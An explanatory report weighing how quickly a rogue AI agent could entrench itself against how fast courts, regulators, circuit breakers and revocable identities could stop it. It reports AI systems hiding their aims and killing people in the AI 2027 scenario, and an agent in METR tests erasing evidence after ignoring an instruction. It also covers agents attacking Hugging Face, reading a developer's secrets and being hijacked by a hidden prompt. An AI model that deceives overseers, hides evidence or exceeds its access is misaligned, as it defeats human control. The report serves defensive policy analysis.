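### How long would entrenchment take?

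Estimates range from months to decades, partly because they measure different things. Some begin when AI systems reach a particular level of ability, and others describe how quickly AI will change the economy. Neither kind measures time from an agent's first harmful act.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a well-known fast timeline. In it, AI systems match the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpass people at almost every kind of thinking by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, the systems hide their real aims while their developer and the government come to depend on them, then kill most people in 2030. In that ending, people probably lose the ability to remove the systems between a few months and two years after the systems match the best programmers, long before the attack.

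This timeline depends mainly on AI systems greatly speeding up AI research, so that each generation quickly produces a better one. It also depends on people giving the systems wide access and failing to notice the systems' goals. If a shortage of chips for experiments slows research, or if monitoring exposes the systems early, entrenchment takes longer or does not happen.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) makes a narrower forecast, suggesting from past trends that AI systems able to automate months-long cyber campaigns could arrive within years, sooner than many defenders are prepared for. It does not estimate how long an agent would then need to entrench itself. Since the paper was published in March, AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would take over its hardest simulated network has proved too cautious.

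An agent would also need to avoid discovery. In tests by METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, one agent ignored an instruction to use a particular piece of software and inserted code to erase the evidence. But METR's researchers did not think any of the models could hide evidence of going rogue on a larger scale, according to Futurism. They warned that this could change without stronger security and monitoring.

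The Hugging Face attack partly supports that judgement, since the agents left plenty of evidence. But evidence helps only if somebody looks at it in time, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack had ended.

Surviving is easier for a rogue AI than gaining power. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and was still infecting old Windows computers more than a decade later, though it never came close to controlling a country. A rogue AI might likewise keep a few copies running on hijacked machines for years and still be unable to get enough chips to grow. It would be entrenched, in that nobody could remove every copy without unacceptable expense or disruption, but it would not have taken over.

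The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are at the slow end of the range of AI forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He thinks society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track, and he recommends making institutions more resilient.

Inventing a better AI model, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, according to an account in the British magazine Prospect. Hospitals have tried AI tools that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the tools have often failed in practice. Self-driving cars have taken much longer than their makers expected because unusual situations keep arising. If AI spreads through important services this slowly, people have time to find problems and refuse to give it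 more control.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that benchmarks can overstate practical usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety matters, but objects that they understate AI's impact. It quotes them rejecting the idea of "AI itself as an agent in determining its future." This is probably the most important disagreement for the speed gap, because a rogue AI would pursue its own goals whether or not anyone had chosen to adopt it.

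The slow view is more convincing about power that people must hand over than about power that an agent can steal. A hospital can take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but an agent can hijack the hospital's computers without approval. But stolen cryptocurrency and hijacked computers fall far short of control over an army, a power grid or a chip factory. To gain that control, an agent would have to persuade or deceive many people, or wait until they had put AI systems in charge.

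Adoption is also uneven. By July 2026, OpenAI had given its own agents powerful tools and large amounts of computing power. If AI developers give agents access much faster than hospitals do, a takeover attempt could begin inside a developer while the rest of the economy is still changing slowly.

Whether a court could act in time depends on which of these estimates is right. If entrenchment took nine months, an injunction as fast as Amazon's first one could arrive in time, as long as detection and attribution were also quick. If it took two years, a typical federal civil trial would come too late, since it takes place almost three years after filing. If it took several decades, even a case as slow as the one against Google would finish in time.

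## How fast can courts and agencies move in an emergency?

A judge can grant an emergency order on the day it is requested, and some officials can act without asking a judge. On 9 April 2021 the FBI applied for permission to delete hackers' software from hundreds of private computers, according to Duo's *FBI Uses Warrant to Remove Webshells from Compromised Exchange Servers*. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the court's order carried the same date. But Microsoft had made the hacking campaign public 38 days earlier. In most cases where courts moved quickly, investigators had spent far longer preparing the request than courts spent granting it.

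### Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order preserves the status quo until a judge can hold a hearing. A preliminary injunction like Amazon's against Perplexity can take months to obtain, but a restraining order can take effect before the other side has filed anything.

The applicant files a complaint, a request for the order and sworn evidence. American judges generally ask whether the applicant is likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without the order. They also weigh that harm against the harm the order would do to the other side, and consider the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot repair, so a company that has lost only a known sum may not qualify.

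The applicant must normally notify the other side before a judge issues an order. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act without notice if two conditions are met. First, sworn facts must clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. Second, the applicant's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and the reasons the court should not require it. A common reason is that a thief who receives notice will move the money. The U.S. Court of International Trade has the same two conditions in its own rules. Lawyers call an order made after hearing only one side "ex parte".

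An order made without notice lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for good reason, for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees.

The order also binds only the parties, their staff and lawyers, and anyone actively working with them, and only once they have received actual notice of it, according to the text of Rule 65 in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. A cloud provider that unknowingly rents computers to a rogue AI may not be bound. If so, the applicant has to name the provider in the case or ask the judge for a separate order that covers it.

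### Seizing domains and property

Some emergency orders let the applicant take control of something instead of telling the defendant to stop. In February 2010, after months of investigation, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that sent huge amounts of spam. The operators controlled it through 277 internet domains. A federal judge in Virginia granted a restraining order on the day Microsoft filed, and VeriSign, which runs the registry of ".com" addresses, disconnected the domains. Microsoft said three days later that it had cut off most of the infected machines.

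In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a court order against Trickbot, another botnet, and disabled 62 of the 69 main servers it had identified. Trickbot's operators tried to add 59 more servers, and by 18 October Microsoft and its partners had disabled all but one of those. Trickbot still survived in a weakened form for more than a year.

A 2016 federal law also lets courts order the ex parte seizure of property to stop a stolen trade secret from spreading. The applicant must show that an ordinary restraining order would fail because the other side would ignore or evade it. Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. An AI developer might be able to use this law against a thief who has its model weights on a server in the United States, but seizing the server would do little good once copies are elsewhere.

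### Warrants to delete malware

The FBI's request of April 2021 concerned servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, a program that handles email. A group that Microsoft called Hafnium and linked to the Chinese state had broken into many of them and left "web shells", small programs that let the hackers return. Microsoft released fixes and a public report on 2 March. Many owners removed the web shells themselves, but hundreds remained at the end of March, according to the Justice Department.

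The FBI therefore asked a court for permission to remove the web shells. Since 2016, a single magistrate judge has been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal court districts, so the FBI did not need a warrant in each one. According to the FBI affidavit that prosecutors released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), agents would contact each web shell, enter its password, copy it as evidence and order the server to delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server and discussed the code with an outside expert. The warrant gave the FBI 14 days to do this, at any hour, and let it wait up to 30 days before telling the servers' owners.

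Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* reports that the work was finished by 13 April, and notes that earlier operations against botnets had usually seized the hackers' control servers and left the victims' machines alone. The response took 42 days from Microsoft's report to the end of the operation. The hackers had been breaking into servers since January. The operation removed only one group's web shells and did not repair the flaw or look for anything else the hackers had installed.

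An operation against PlugX, malware used by another group of Chinese state-backed hackers, was much slower. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found a server that controlled infected machines, and French police had control of it by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. The first American warrant came in August 2024, about 11 months after Sekoia's discovery. The FBI had spent months identifying infected computers in the United States, according to The Record.

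The Justice Department said the FBI used nine successive warrants to delete the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Hackers had been using PlugX since at least 2014, so some victims may have waited ten years. The delay probably reflects the difficulty of finding the machines and working with another country's police more than reluctance by the court.

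### Freezing money

An English court will usually grant a freezing order if the applicant has a good arguable case, the defendant has assets, and there is a real risk that the defendant will hide or spend them before judgment. The applicant can apply without notifying the defendant, but must tell the judge about facts that count against the request and must normally promise to pay for any loss the order wrongly causes.

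English judges have adapted these orders to stolen cryptocurrency. On 6 June 2021, someone got into the accounts that Fetch.ai, a technology company, held at the exchange Binance. Within about an hour, the intruder had sold the company's holdings to other accounts for far less than they were worth, losing it about $2.6 million. The High Court in London granted a worldwide freezing order against "persons unknown" on 15 July, 39 days after the theft, and told Binance to help identify them. The order could help only if some of the money was still at an exchange that would obey it. The fastest thieves in Global Ledger's study would have laundered the money long before the court acted.

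The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, moved much faster in 2013. On 13 February, somebody used a Swiss account to buy options that would gain value if shares in the food company Heinz rose. The next day, Heinz announced that it had agreed to a takeover, and the options gained about $1.7 million. On 15 February, the SEC sued "unknown traders" and obtained an emergency freeze on the account. It later identified the traders as two Brazilian brothers, who agreed in October to pay almost $5 million.

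The SEC could act in a day because brokers keep records of every trade and the suspicious profit was still in the account. It also had stronger legal powers than most victims. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just so a private claimant can collect damages later. State courts offer other ways to hold property, and a claimant who can trace its own stolen money has a better chance of getting a freeze.

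### Agency orders and Silicon Valley Bank

Some agencies can issue orders that take effect at once, and any court challenge comes afterwards. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day. It could do so because it already had the power to ground unsafe aircraft and knew which airlines flew them.

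The closure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a stronger example because the harm itself moved very quickly. On Wednesday 8 March the bank, which served technology companies and their investors, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of investments and needed new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits (California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, 2023). Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later put the share at nearly 30 percent in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023*, but the department's figures support the lower share.

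Silicon Valley Bank ended Thursday with a cash balance of minus $958 million. Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023) reports that Federal Reserve staff worked with the bank through the evening and into the next morning to arrange emergency borrowing. Early on Friday, the bank told regulators to expect another $100 billion in withdrawals that day, Banking Dive reported. California's financial commissioner closed the bank the same day and put the FDIC in charge.

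The response came about a day after the run began, too late to stop the first $42 billion from leaving, but it prevented a loss more than twice as large.

The commissioner did not need a judge's permission. *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023), the document that closed the bank, is two pages long. It found that the bank was insolvent, short of cash and operating unsafely, and cited a state law that already allowed the commissioner to take over such a bank. The evidence was also simple, because a negative cash balance is much easier to establish than the danger of an AI agent's behaviour.

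About 20 full-time staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank, according to National Mortgage News' *Hearing pries details from regulators on SVB, Signature failures*. In late 2021, they found weaknesses in how it managed its cash. Barr (2023) told senators in *Bank Oversight* that the full extent of the bank's vulnerability was not apparent until the run. As the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, he had some interest in presenting the run as hard to foresee. Even so, years of supervision did not lead anyone to act before the withdrawals began.

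The FDIC had a procedure for closing banks and had closed hundreds after the 2008 financial crisis. Its model timeline for a large regional bank allowed up to 90 days for final preparations, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), but in this case it had one day. The bank had been on a watch list for 323 days, but it collapsed so fast that the FDIC skipped the next stage of monitoring.

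The inspector general also found gaps in staff training and in exercises across the agency's divisions. In the branch that plans and leads such closures, 28 of 97 posts were vacant just before the failure. So the FDIC had an established procedure but had not rehearsed it well for a bank this large. In 2026 the inspector general warned that further staff cuts might have left the agency less prepared for a crisis, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

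The closure caused a second emergency, because more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured and some companies feared they could not pay their staff. On Sunday 12 March, the Treasury Secretary approved an exception that let the FDIC guarantee all the deposits. When officials order something to stop quickly, they may also have to decide quickly what to do about the people who depended on it.

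### The automatic stay

Bankruptcy law has an even faster order. When a person or company files for bankruptcy in the United States, section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code immediately bars most creditors from suing, collecting debts or seizing the debtor's property. No judge has to approve this "automatic stay", because the filing itself has the force of an order. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed in the early hours of Monday 15 September 2008, and the stay applied from that moment.

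A creditor who objects must ask the court to lift the stay, so delay now hurts the creditor. The stay preserves the situation without deciding who is right. If it turns out to be unjustified, the usual harm is that creditors wait longer for their money, which makes it easier to accept an order that nobody has reviewed.

The automatic stay has limits, some of them meant to prevent abuse. If a court dismissed an individual's earlier bankruptcy case within the past year, the stay in a new case generally ends after 30 days. If courts dismissed two or more cases in that year, no stay begins automatically. The stay also doesn't block criminal prosecutions or most action by regulators. When Lehman went bankrupt, many of its trading partners could legally end their contracts with it at once.

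The stay takes no time to authorise, but somebody must still carry it out. A lender's software may keep taking automatic payments from the debtor's account until an employee hears about the filing and changes the settings. Under American law, the stay covers the debtor's property anywhere in the world, but a foreign creditor with no business in the United States may ignore it.

### What the fast cases share

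The table below compares the main cases. For Silicon Valley Bank, discovery means the day the run began.

| Case | Discovery to application | Application to order | Order to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac domains, 2010 | Months | Same day | About 3 days |
| Heinz options, 2013 | 1 day after the takeover announcement | Same day | Exact time not published |
| Hafnium web shells, 2021 | 38 days after Microsoft's report | Same day | Within 4 days |
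| Fetch.ai, 2021 | 39 days to the order | Included in the 39 days | Exact time not published |
| PlugX, 2023 to 2025 | About 11 months to the first warrant | Included in the 11 months | Up to 5 months |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | No application needed | 1 day from the start of the run | Same day |

Courts and agencies acted quickly when they had a known target, an intermediary that would obey, power over the people and machines involved, and a plan made in advance. Whether these conditions would hold for a rogue AI depends on where it is running. Suppose a rogue AI has copies on rented computers in the United States, France and a third country that ignores American court orders, and more copies on hijacked home computers.

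Investigators could go to court before they had worked out who built the agent, because judges have issued orders against unknown botnet operators, thieves and traders. But each order still needed something to act on, such as a domain, an account or the location of a file. The Hafnium web shells stayed where the hackers had left them while the FBI compiled its list of them. If an agent moved to new computers every day, a list that took weeks to prepare would be out of date by the time a judge approved it.

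The American and French cloud providers would probably obey a court order, perhaps within hours. The hijacked home computers would be harder to clean, because their owners might not know about the agent or how to remove it. The FBI removed the web shells and PlugX by sending commands that the hackers' software accepted. An agent might not accept such commands, and internet providers might then have to disconnect each machine.

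The number of countries involved may be the greatest difficulty. The Hafnium warrant covered only servers in the United States, although the FBI's affidavit cites reports of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers affected worldwide. Police in different countries worked together against PlugX, but that does not show they could do so in a weekend. If five countries each had an independent 90 percent chance of acting within a day, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 percent. One country's delay would matter if a single surviving copy of an agent could restart the others.

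Governments could prepare by agreeing on contacts in each country, drafting orders in advance and arranging for judges and cloud providers to be available at night. The technical method for disabling an agent would be the hardest part to prepare, because nobody can test it on an agent they have never seen. The FBI could test its command because it had already studied the web shells.

Courts and agencies can act more easily while the agent is still on its developer's computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. Emergency orders work best when a company can stop its agent but refuses to, and much less well after the agent has escaped.

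### The danger of hearing one side

A judge who hears only the applicant is more likely to make a mistake. In June 2014, a federal judge in Nevada let Microsoft take over more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that provides web addresses for home computers and small businesses. Criminals were using some of these addresses to control malware. Microsoft planned to block only the harmful traffic, but its systems failed to pass on much of the rest, and No-IP said millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

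A quick hearing with No-IP might have prevented this, since the company said it would have blocked the addresses itself if Microsoft had asked. But warning the criminals would have given them time to move. In such cases, it may be best to notify the intermediary, if it is trustworthy, but not the suspect.

In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for deciding when the risk of a mistaken order may be worth taking. Under the formula, a court should grant the order if P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂, where P is the chance that the applicant is right, H₁ is the harm to the applicant if the court refuses, and H₂ is the harm to the other side if the court grants the order. If an agent could cause $100 million in damage and a pause would cost its owner $1 million, the formula favours a pause even at a 1 percent chance that the applicant is right. If hospitals relied on the agent and a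 pause would cost $50 million, the chance would have to be more than one in three.

Most courts would not grant an order on a 1 percent chance, because the Supreme Court requires applicants for a preliminary injunction to show that they are likely to succeed. The formula also depends on estimates, which come entirely from the applicant in an ex parte hearing. An AI company could exaggerate the danger of a rival's agent to get it switched off for two weeks.

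The safeguards in Rule 65 are meant to limit such mistakes. Besides the 14-day limit, the rule requires the court to hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction as early as possible, and to dissolve the order if the applicant does not pursue its request. The other side can ask the court to end the order on two days' notice, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The applicant must normally put up money to cover losses if the order was wrong, but the federal government does not have to.

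These protections do less for people who are not part of the case. In November 2010, American officials seized the domain of Dajaz1, a music blog they suspected of copyright infringement. They returned it about a year later without filing charges. A business whose website went down because it shared a server with a rogue AI might not know which court to ask. The FBI's malware warrants dealt with this problem more carefully, since agents had tested the command, could delete only the listed files and had to make reasonable efforts to tell the owners afterwards.

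It is hard to say how often one-sided orders are wrong. Many of these cases settle, or end in a default judgment because the defendant never appears, so no court hears an opponent challenge the applicant's evidence. A rogue AI with no owner would probably lose by default too, so any challenge to a mistaken order would have to come from people who used the same computers or relied on the AI's services.

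## What do automatic brakes in finance show?

An exchange can stop trading within seconds, without a judge and without knowing who caused the trouble, because it sets the rules for stopping in advance and software applies them. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused one futures contract for five seconds, and its price stopped falling. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao with manipulating the same market. But automatic brakes have failed too, sometimes because they measured the wrong thing and sometimes because nobody had connected them to the system they were meant to stop.

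### The Flash Crash

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses trading records to reconstruct a sudden fall and recovery in the price of the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23. At 2:45:28 p.m., when buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), pressure to sell eased and interest in buying grew during the pause.

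A five-second pause gives people hardly any time to think. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that it works by removing the advantage of being first. The fastest traders had been racing to take the last few orders at each price before slower traders could reach them. This made the crash worse, though it did not cause it. If trading stops briefly and reopens with an auction, buyers and sellers can submit their orders together. The timing of the recovery supports this explanation, though nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause.

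The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges were later able to cancel these trades because they had a record of both sides of each one, and American share sales then took three days to settle.

The legal response was much slower. Regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Neither report named Sarao. The CFTC did not accuse him until 2015. It alleged that he had put almost $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini in the two hours before the fall, and that he had used the same program on more than 400 trading days between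 April 2010 and April 2015 (CFTC, 2015).

If that is right, he carried on for five years while investigators worked out what he had done. In his guilty plea, he admitted to manipulation until at least April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, almost ten years after the crash, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported. As a result of the case, he also agreed to give up almost $13 million. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but the exchange could pause trading without settling that question.

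### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost control of its software. A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant for the new code switched it on. The old program no longer had a working check for whether a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market.

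The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the result. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 different shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Senior staff saw the trades piling up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where the trades came from. One attempted repair made things worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those too.

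Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and its main monitoring screen relied on a person to know the limit and notice a breach. Knight's systems had also sent 97 e-mails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and no one acted on them.

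The SEC issued its order on 16 October 2013, 441 days after the accident. It was the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, but Knight had lost about 38 times as much in the accident itself, so the fine added little to its reasons to be careful. The rule was in force on the day of the accident, but only working software could have enforced it in time.

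### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. They did not trigger in 2010 because the Dow did not fall far enough, and regulators then approved lower thresholds based on the S&P 500. The table shows the current rules, with an example in which the index closed at 6,000 the day before.

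| Fall from the previous close | Index level in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 5,580 | 15-minute halt |
| 13 percent | 5,220 | 15-minute halt |
| 20 percent | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes.

A second system sets price bands for individual companies' shares and for funds that trade like shares. For most large companies, the bands are 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Smaller companies have wider bands.

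Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100. Nobody may trade them below $95 or above $105. If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $95 and it stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction.

The bands move with the average price, so a share that drifts down slowly can lose much more than 5 percent in a day without a halt. The bands are designed to catch sudden jumps, not to keep a share at any particular price.

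### Do halts help?

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. Trading stopped 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds, accounted for 1,058 of the halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80 percent of these products had no halts, while the other 327 averaged more than three each.

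Repeated halts suggest that the first one did not solve the problem. Professional traders called market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. That morning many of the shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so market makers could not tell what the funds were worth. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage firm, told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions after a halt, which kept the cycle of halts going. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported another complaint, that five minutes had sometimes been too short for the market to settle.

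The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents the fund industry, thought the halts had worked and blamed the exchanges' differing rules for reopening trading. The ICI had an interest in defending the funds, but the SEC did approve common reopening procedures in January 2017, 17 months after the halts. People still need a long time to fix a bad rule, even when software applies it in seconds.

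Some halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. The bands apply to rises as well as falls, so a fund that had fallen much too far could not return quickly to a sensible price.

Meanwhile, the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. SEC staff, in an analysis reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, traced this to how the S&P 500 was calculated. Until a share opened on the New York Stock Exchange, the index used its closing price from Friday. By 9:35 a.m., only 38 percent of the index's NYSE-listed companies had opened. The published index therefore fell just 5.2 percent, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 percent. With up-to-date prices, the index would probably have crossed the breaker's 7 percent threshold.

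The market-wide halt triggered four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, but the group included the exchanges, which were judging their own rules. The halts did not prevent losses, and on 16 March the index closed almost 12 percent down. Investors had good reasons to sell, so a halt could only give them time to sell in a more orderly way.

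China's experience was much worse. Its market-wide circuit breaker came into force in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and a full closure after 7 percent. The thresholds were so close that after the first halt, investors had reason to sell at once, before the second locked them in. On 7 January, the market closed for the day after about 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

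Economists call this rush a magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier than planned, which makes prices less stable and the halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a later model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

In a 2019 study, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order records to compare individual shares whose trading was paused with similar shares whose trading was not. They found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a better price, but trading was more volatile afterwards. Halts therefore seem most useful when a price has moved away from what buyers would pay if they had a moment to respond, and less useful when the bad news is real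 or people can see the halt coming.

### Recalling a bank transfer

A bank can freeze an account that receives stolen money, although no central body can stop all transfers the way an exchange can stop all trading. The FBI uses its "financial fraud kill chain" to try to get the account frozen before the thief moves the money. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint online. An FBI team then sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The FBI doesn't need a court order to make this request.

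In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records that banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 percent. The rate was 61 percent for transfers within the United States and, by subtraction, about 52 percent for transfers abroad. Victims may still have to prove that the frozen money is theirs before they get it back.

These cases are also a small selection. Reported losses to online crime reached $21 billion that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Banks froze about 3 percent of that total through this process. Many victims paid in cryptocurrency or noticed the fraud too late for a recall.

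The FBI urges victims to report immediately, and its guidance for international transfers has set a limit of 72 hours. But its annual figures do not separate cases by how quickly the victim reported them, so they cannot show how much more money is lost with each hour of delay. Individual cases suggest that knowing whom to contact also matters. In August 2025, some home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers tried to reach the receiving bank without success. When the FBI team asked, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

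An earlier freeze can also protect the next victim. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that the team had reported the month before. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money.

The success rate fell from 71 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025. One possible reason is that the type of fraud has changed. The FBI says that thieves who take over a victim's bank account may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks. If a staff member needed ten minutes to prepare each request, 50 requests would take more than eight hours. The thief needs only software to send the payments, and an AI agent could presumably send them too.

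### Freezing dollar-backed tokens

Some cryptocurrencies have a central point of control. Companies such as Tether issue tokens worth one dollar each and keep assets to back them. The program that runs the tokens lets the company freeze those held at any address, wherever the owner lives. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer with this power. After the Bybit theft, Tether quickly froze about $181,000 of its tokens, but almost all of the stolen money was in ether.

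Even a token freeze can be slow enough for the owner to move the tokens first. Tether requires more than one authorised person to approve each freeze. The first approval appears on the public blockchain, and the address remains usable until the others follow. AMLBot, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reported in May 2025 that one freeze took 44 minutes from the first approval to the last. In that time, the owner could have seen the first approval and emptied the address.

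AMLBot calculated that people had moved about $78 million out of Tether's reach during such gaps since 2017. On Tron, one of the main blockchains that carry Tether's tokens, owners had moved money this way from 170 of the 3,480 addresses that Tether blocked, or just under 5 percent. Most owners therefore either did not notice the warning or did not react in time. An agent that checked the blockchain every few seconds would not have this difficulty. AMLBot counted from Tether's first approval, so its figures leave out the time that police or victims spent persuading the company to act.

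Requiring several approvals protects against a mistaken or dishonest freeze. Tether could keep that protection and close most of the gap by collecting the approvals privately and publishing only the final order.

### What carries over to AI agents

The five-second pause worked partly because the E-mini traded only on one exchange. Similarly, a developer can stop everything an AI agent does from one place if the agent still runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI's alert of 19 July 2026, like Knight's $2 million limit, depended on people to act on it. If the alert had paused OpenAI's agents automatically, they would probably have read far fewer of the company's stored secrets.

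An agent with copies on several companies' computers is more like the shares that kept falling after trading in the E-mini stopped. Each company can halt only the copies on its own machines, and the others can keep running.

Price also gives markets a measure of trouble that everyone accepts, although the circuit breaker relied on misleading, stale prices in 2015. No such measure exists for the harm an agent is doing. A company can count an agent's payments, logins or connections to outside systems, but an agent testing security may produce alarming counts while doing what its developer wants.

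Knight's case suggests the more modest approach of limiting what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise harm. A company with a firm spending limit of $1,000 a day does not need to know why an agent tries to spend $1 million. Limits work less well for software and secrets, because an agent can do great damage by copying one small file. They also depend on the agent being unable to change them or divide its activity among accounts that nobody adds together.

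Mistakes about when to stop an AI agent would also often do more harm than similar mistakes in finance. Investors can usually wait five minutes to sell a fund, but a hospital that relies on an agent may not be able to wait. Exchanges can cancel some bad trades afterwards, while nobody can reliably undo the copying of a file.

Finally, people still have to decide what to do after a halt. In a market, thousands of traders use the time to reconsider their orders, and trading resumes without anyone having to declare it safe. With an AI agent, somebody has to find out what went wrong, which may take weeks, so a pause that ended automatically after 15 minutes would achieve little. The agent could instead stay off until a responsible person approved its return, but that person might approve it too early, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the ExploitGym tests resume on 7 July.

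## Could the law be enforced on AI agents automatically?

Software can block an AI agent's payment or cancel its login within seconds, but nobody has shown that software can apply the law to agents more generally. Unlike a circuit breaker in a financial market, which only has to react to a price, automated enforcement would have to establish who is responsible for an agent and what the agent may do, then act without a person deciding each case.

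Researchers have proposed giving agents identities that others can revoke, training agents to refuse illegal acts, and checking each act against legal documents that software can read.

### Revocable identities

The police can look up a car's owner from its licence plate, but passers-by can't. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for agents. A service confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to one running copy of an agent. That copy receives a unique ID, which cryptography makes hard to forge. The ID can carry certificates, which are claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. A trusted intermediary can keep the owner's name private and reveal it only when necessary, for example for legal action.

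Suppose a travel company's agent books and pays for hotels, and a hidden message on a website tricks it into paying a thief. The bank notices the unusual payments and revokes the agent's permission to pay. If the agent has created other agents to help it, their IDs link back to it, so the bank can stop them too. The company's other agents keep working. The bank can do this before anyone learns who the thief is, and without a court order if its terms of service already allow it.

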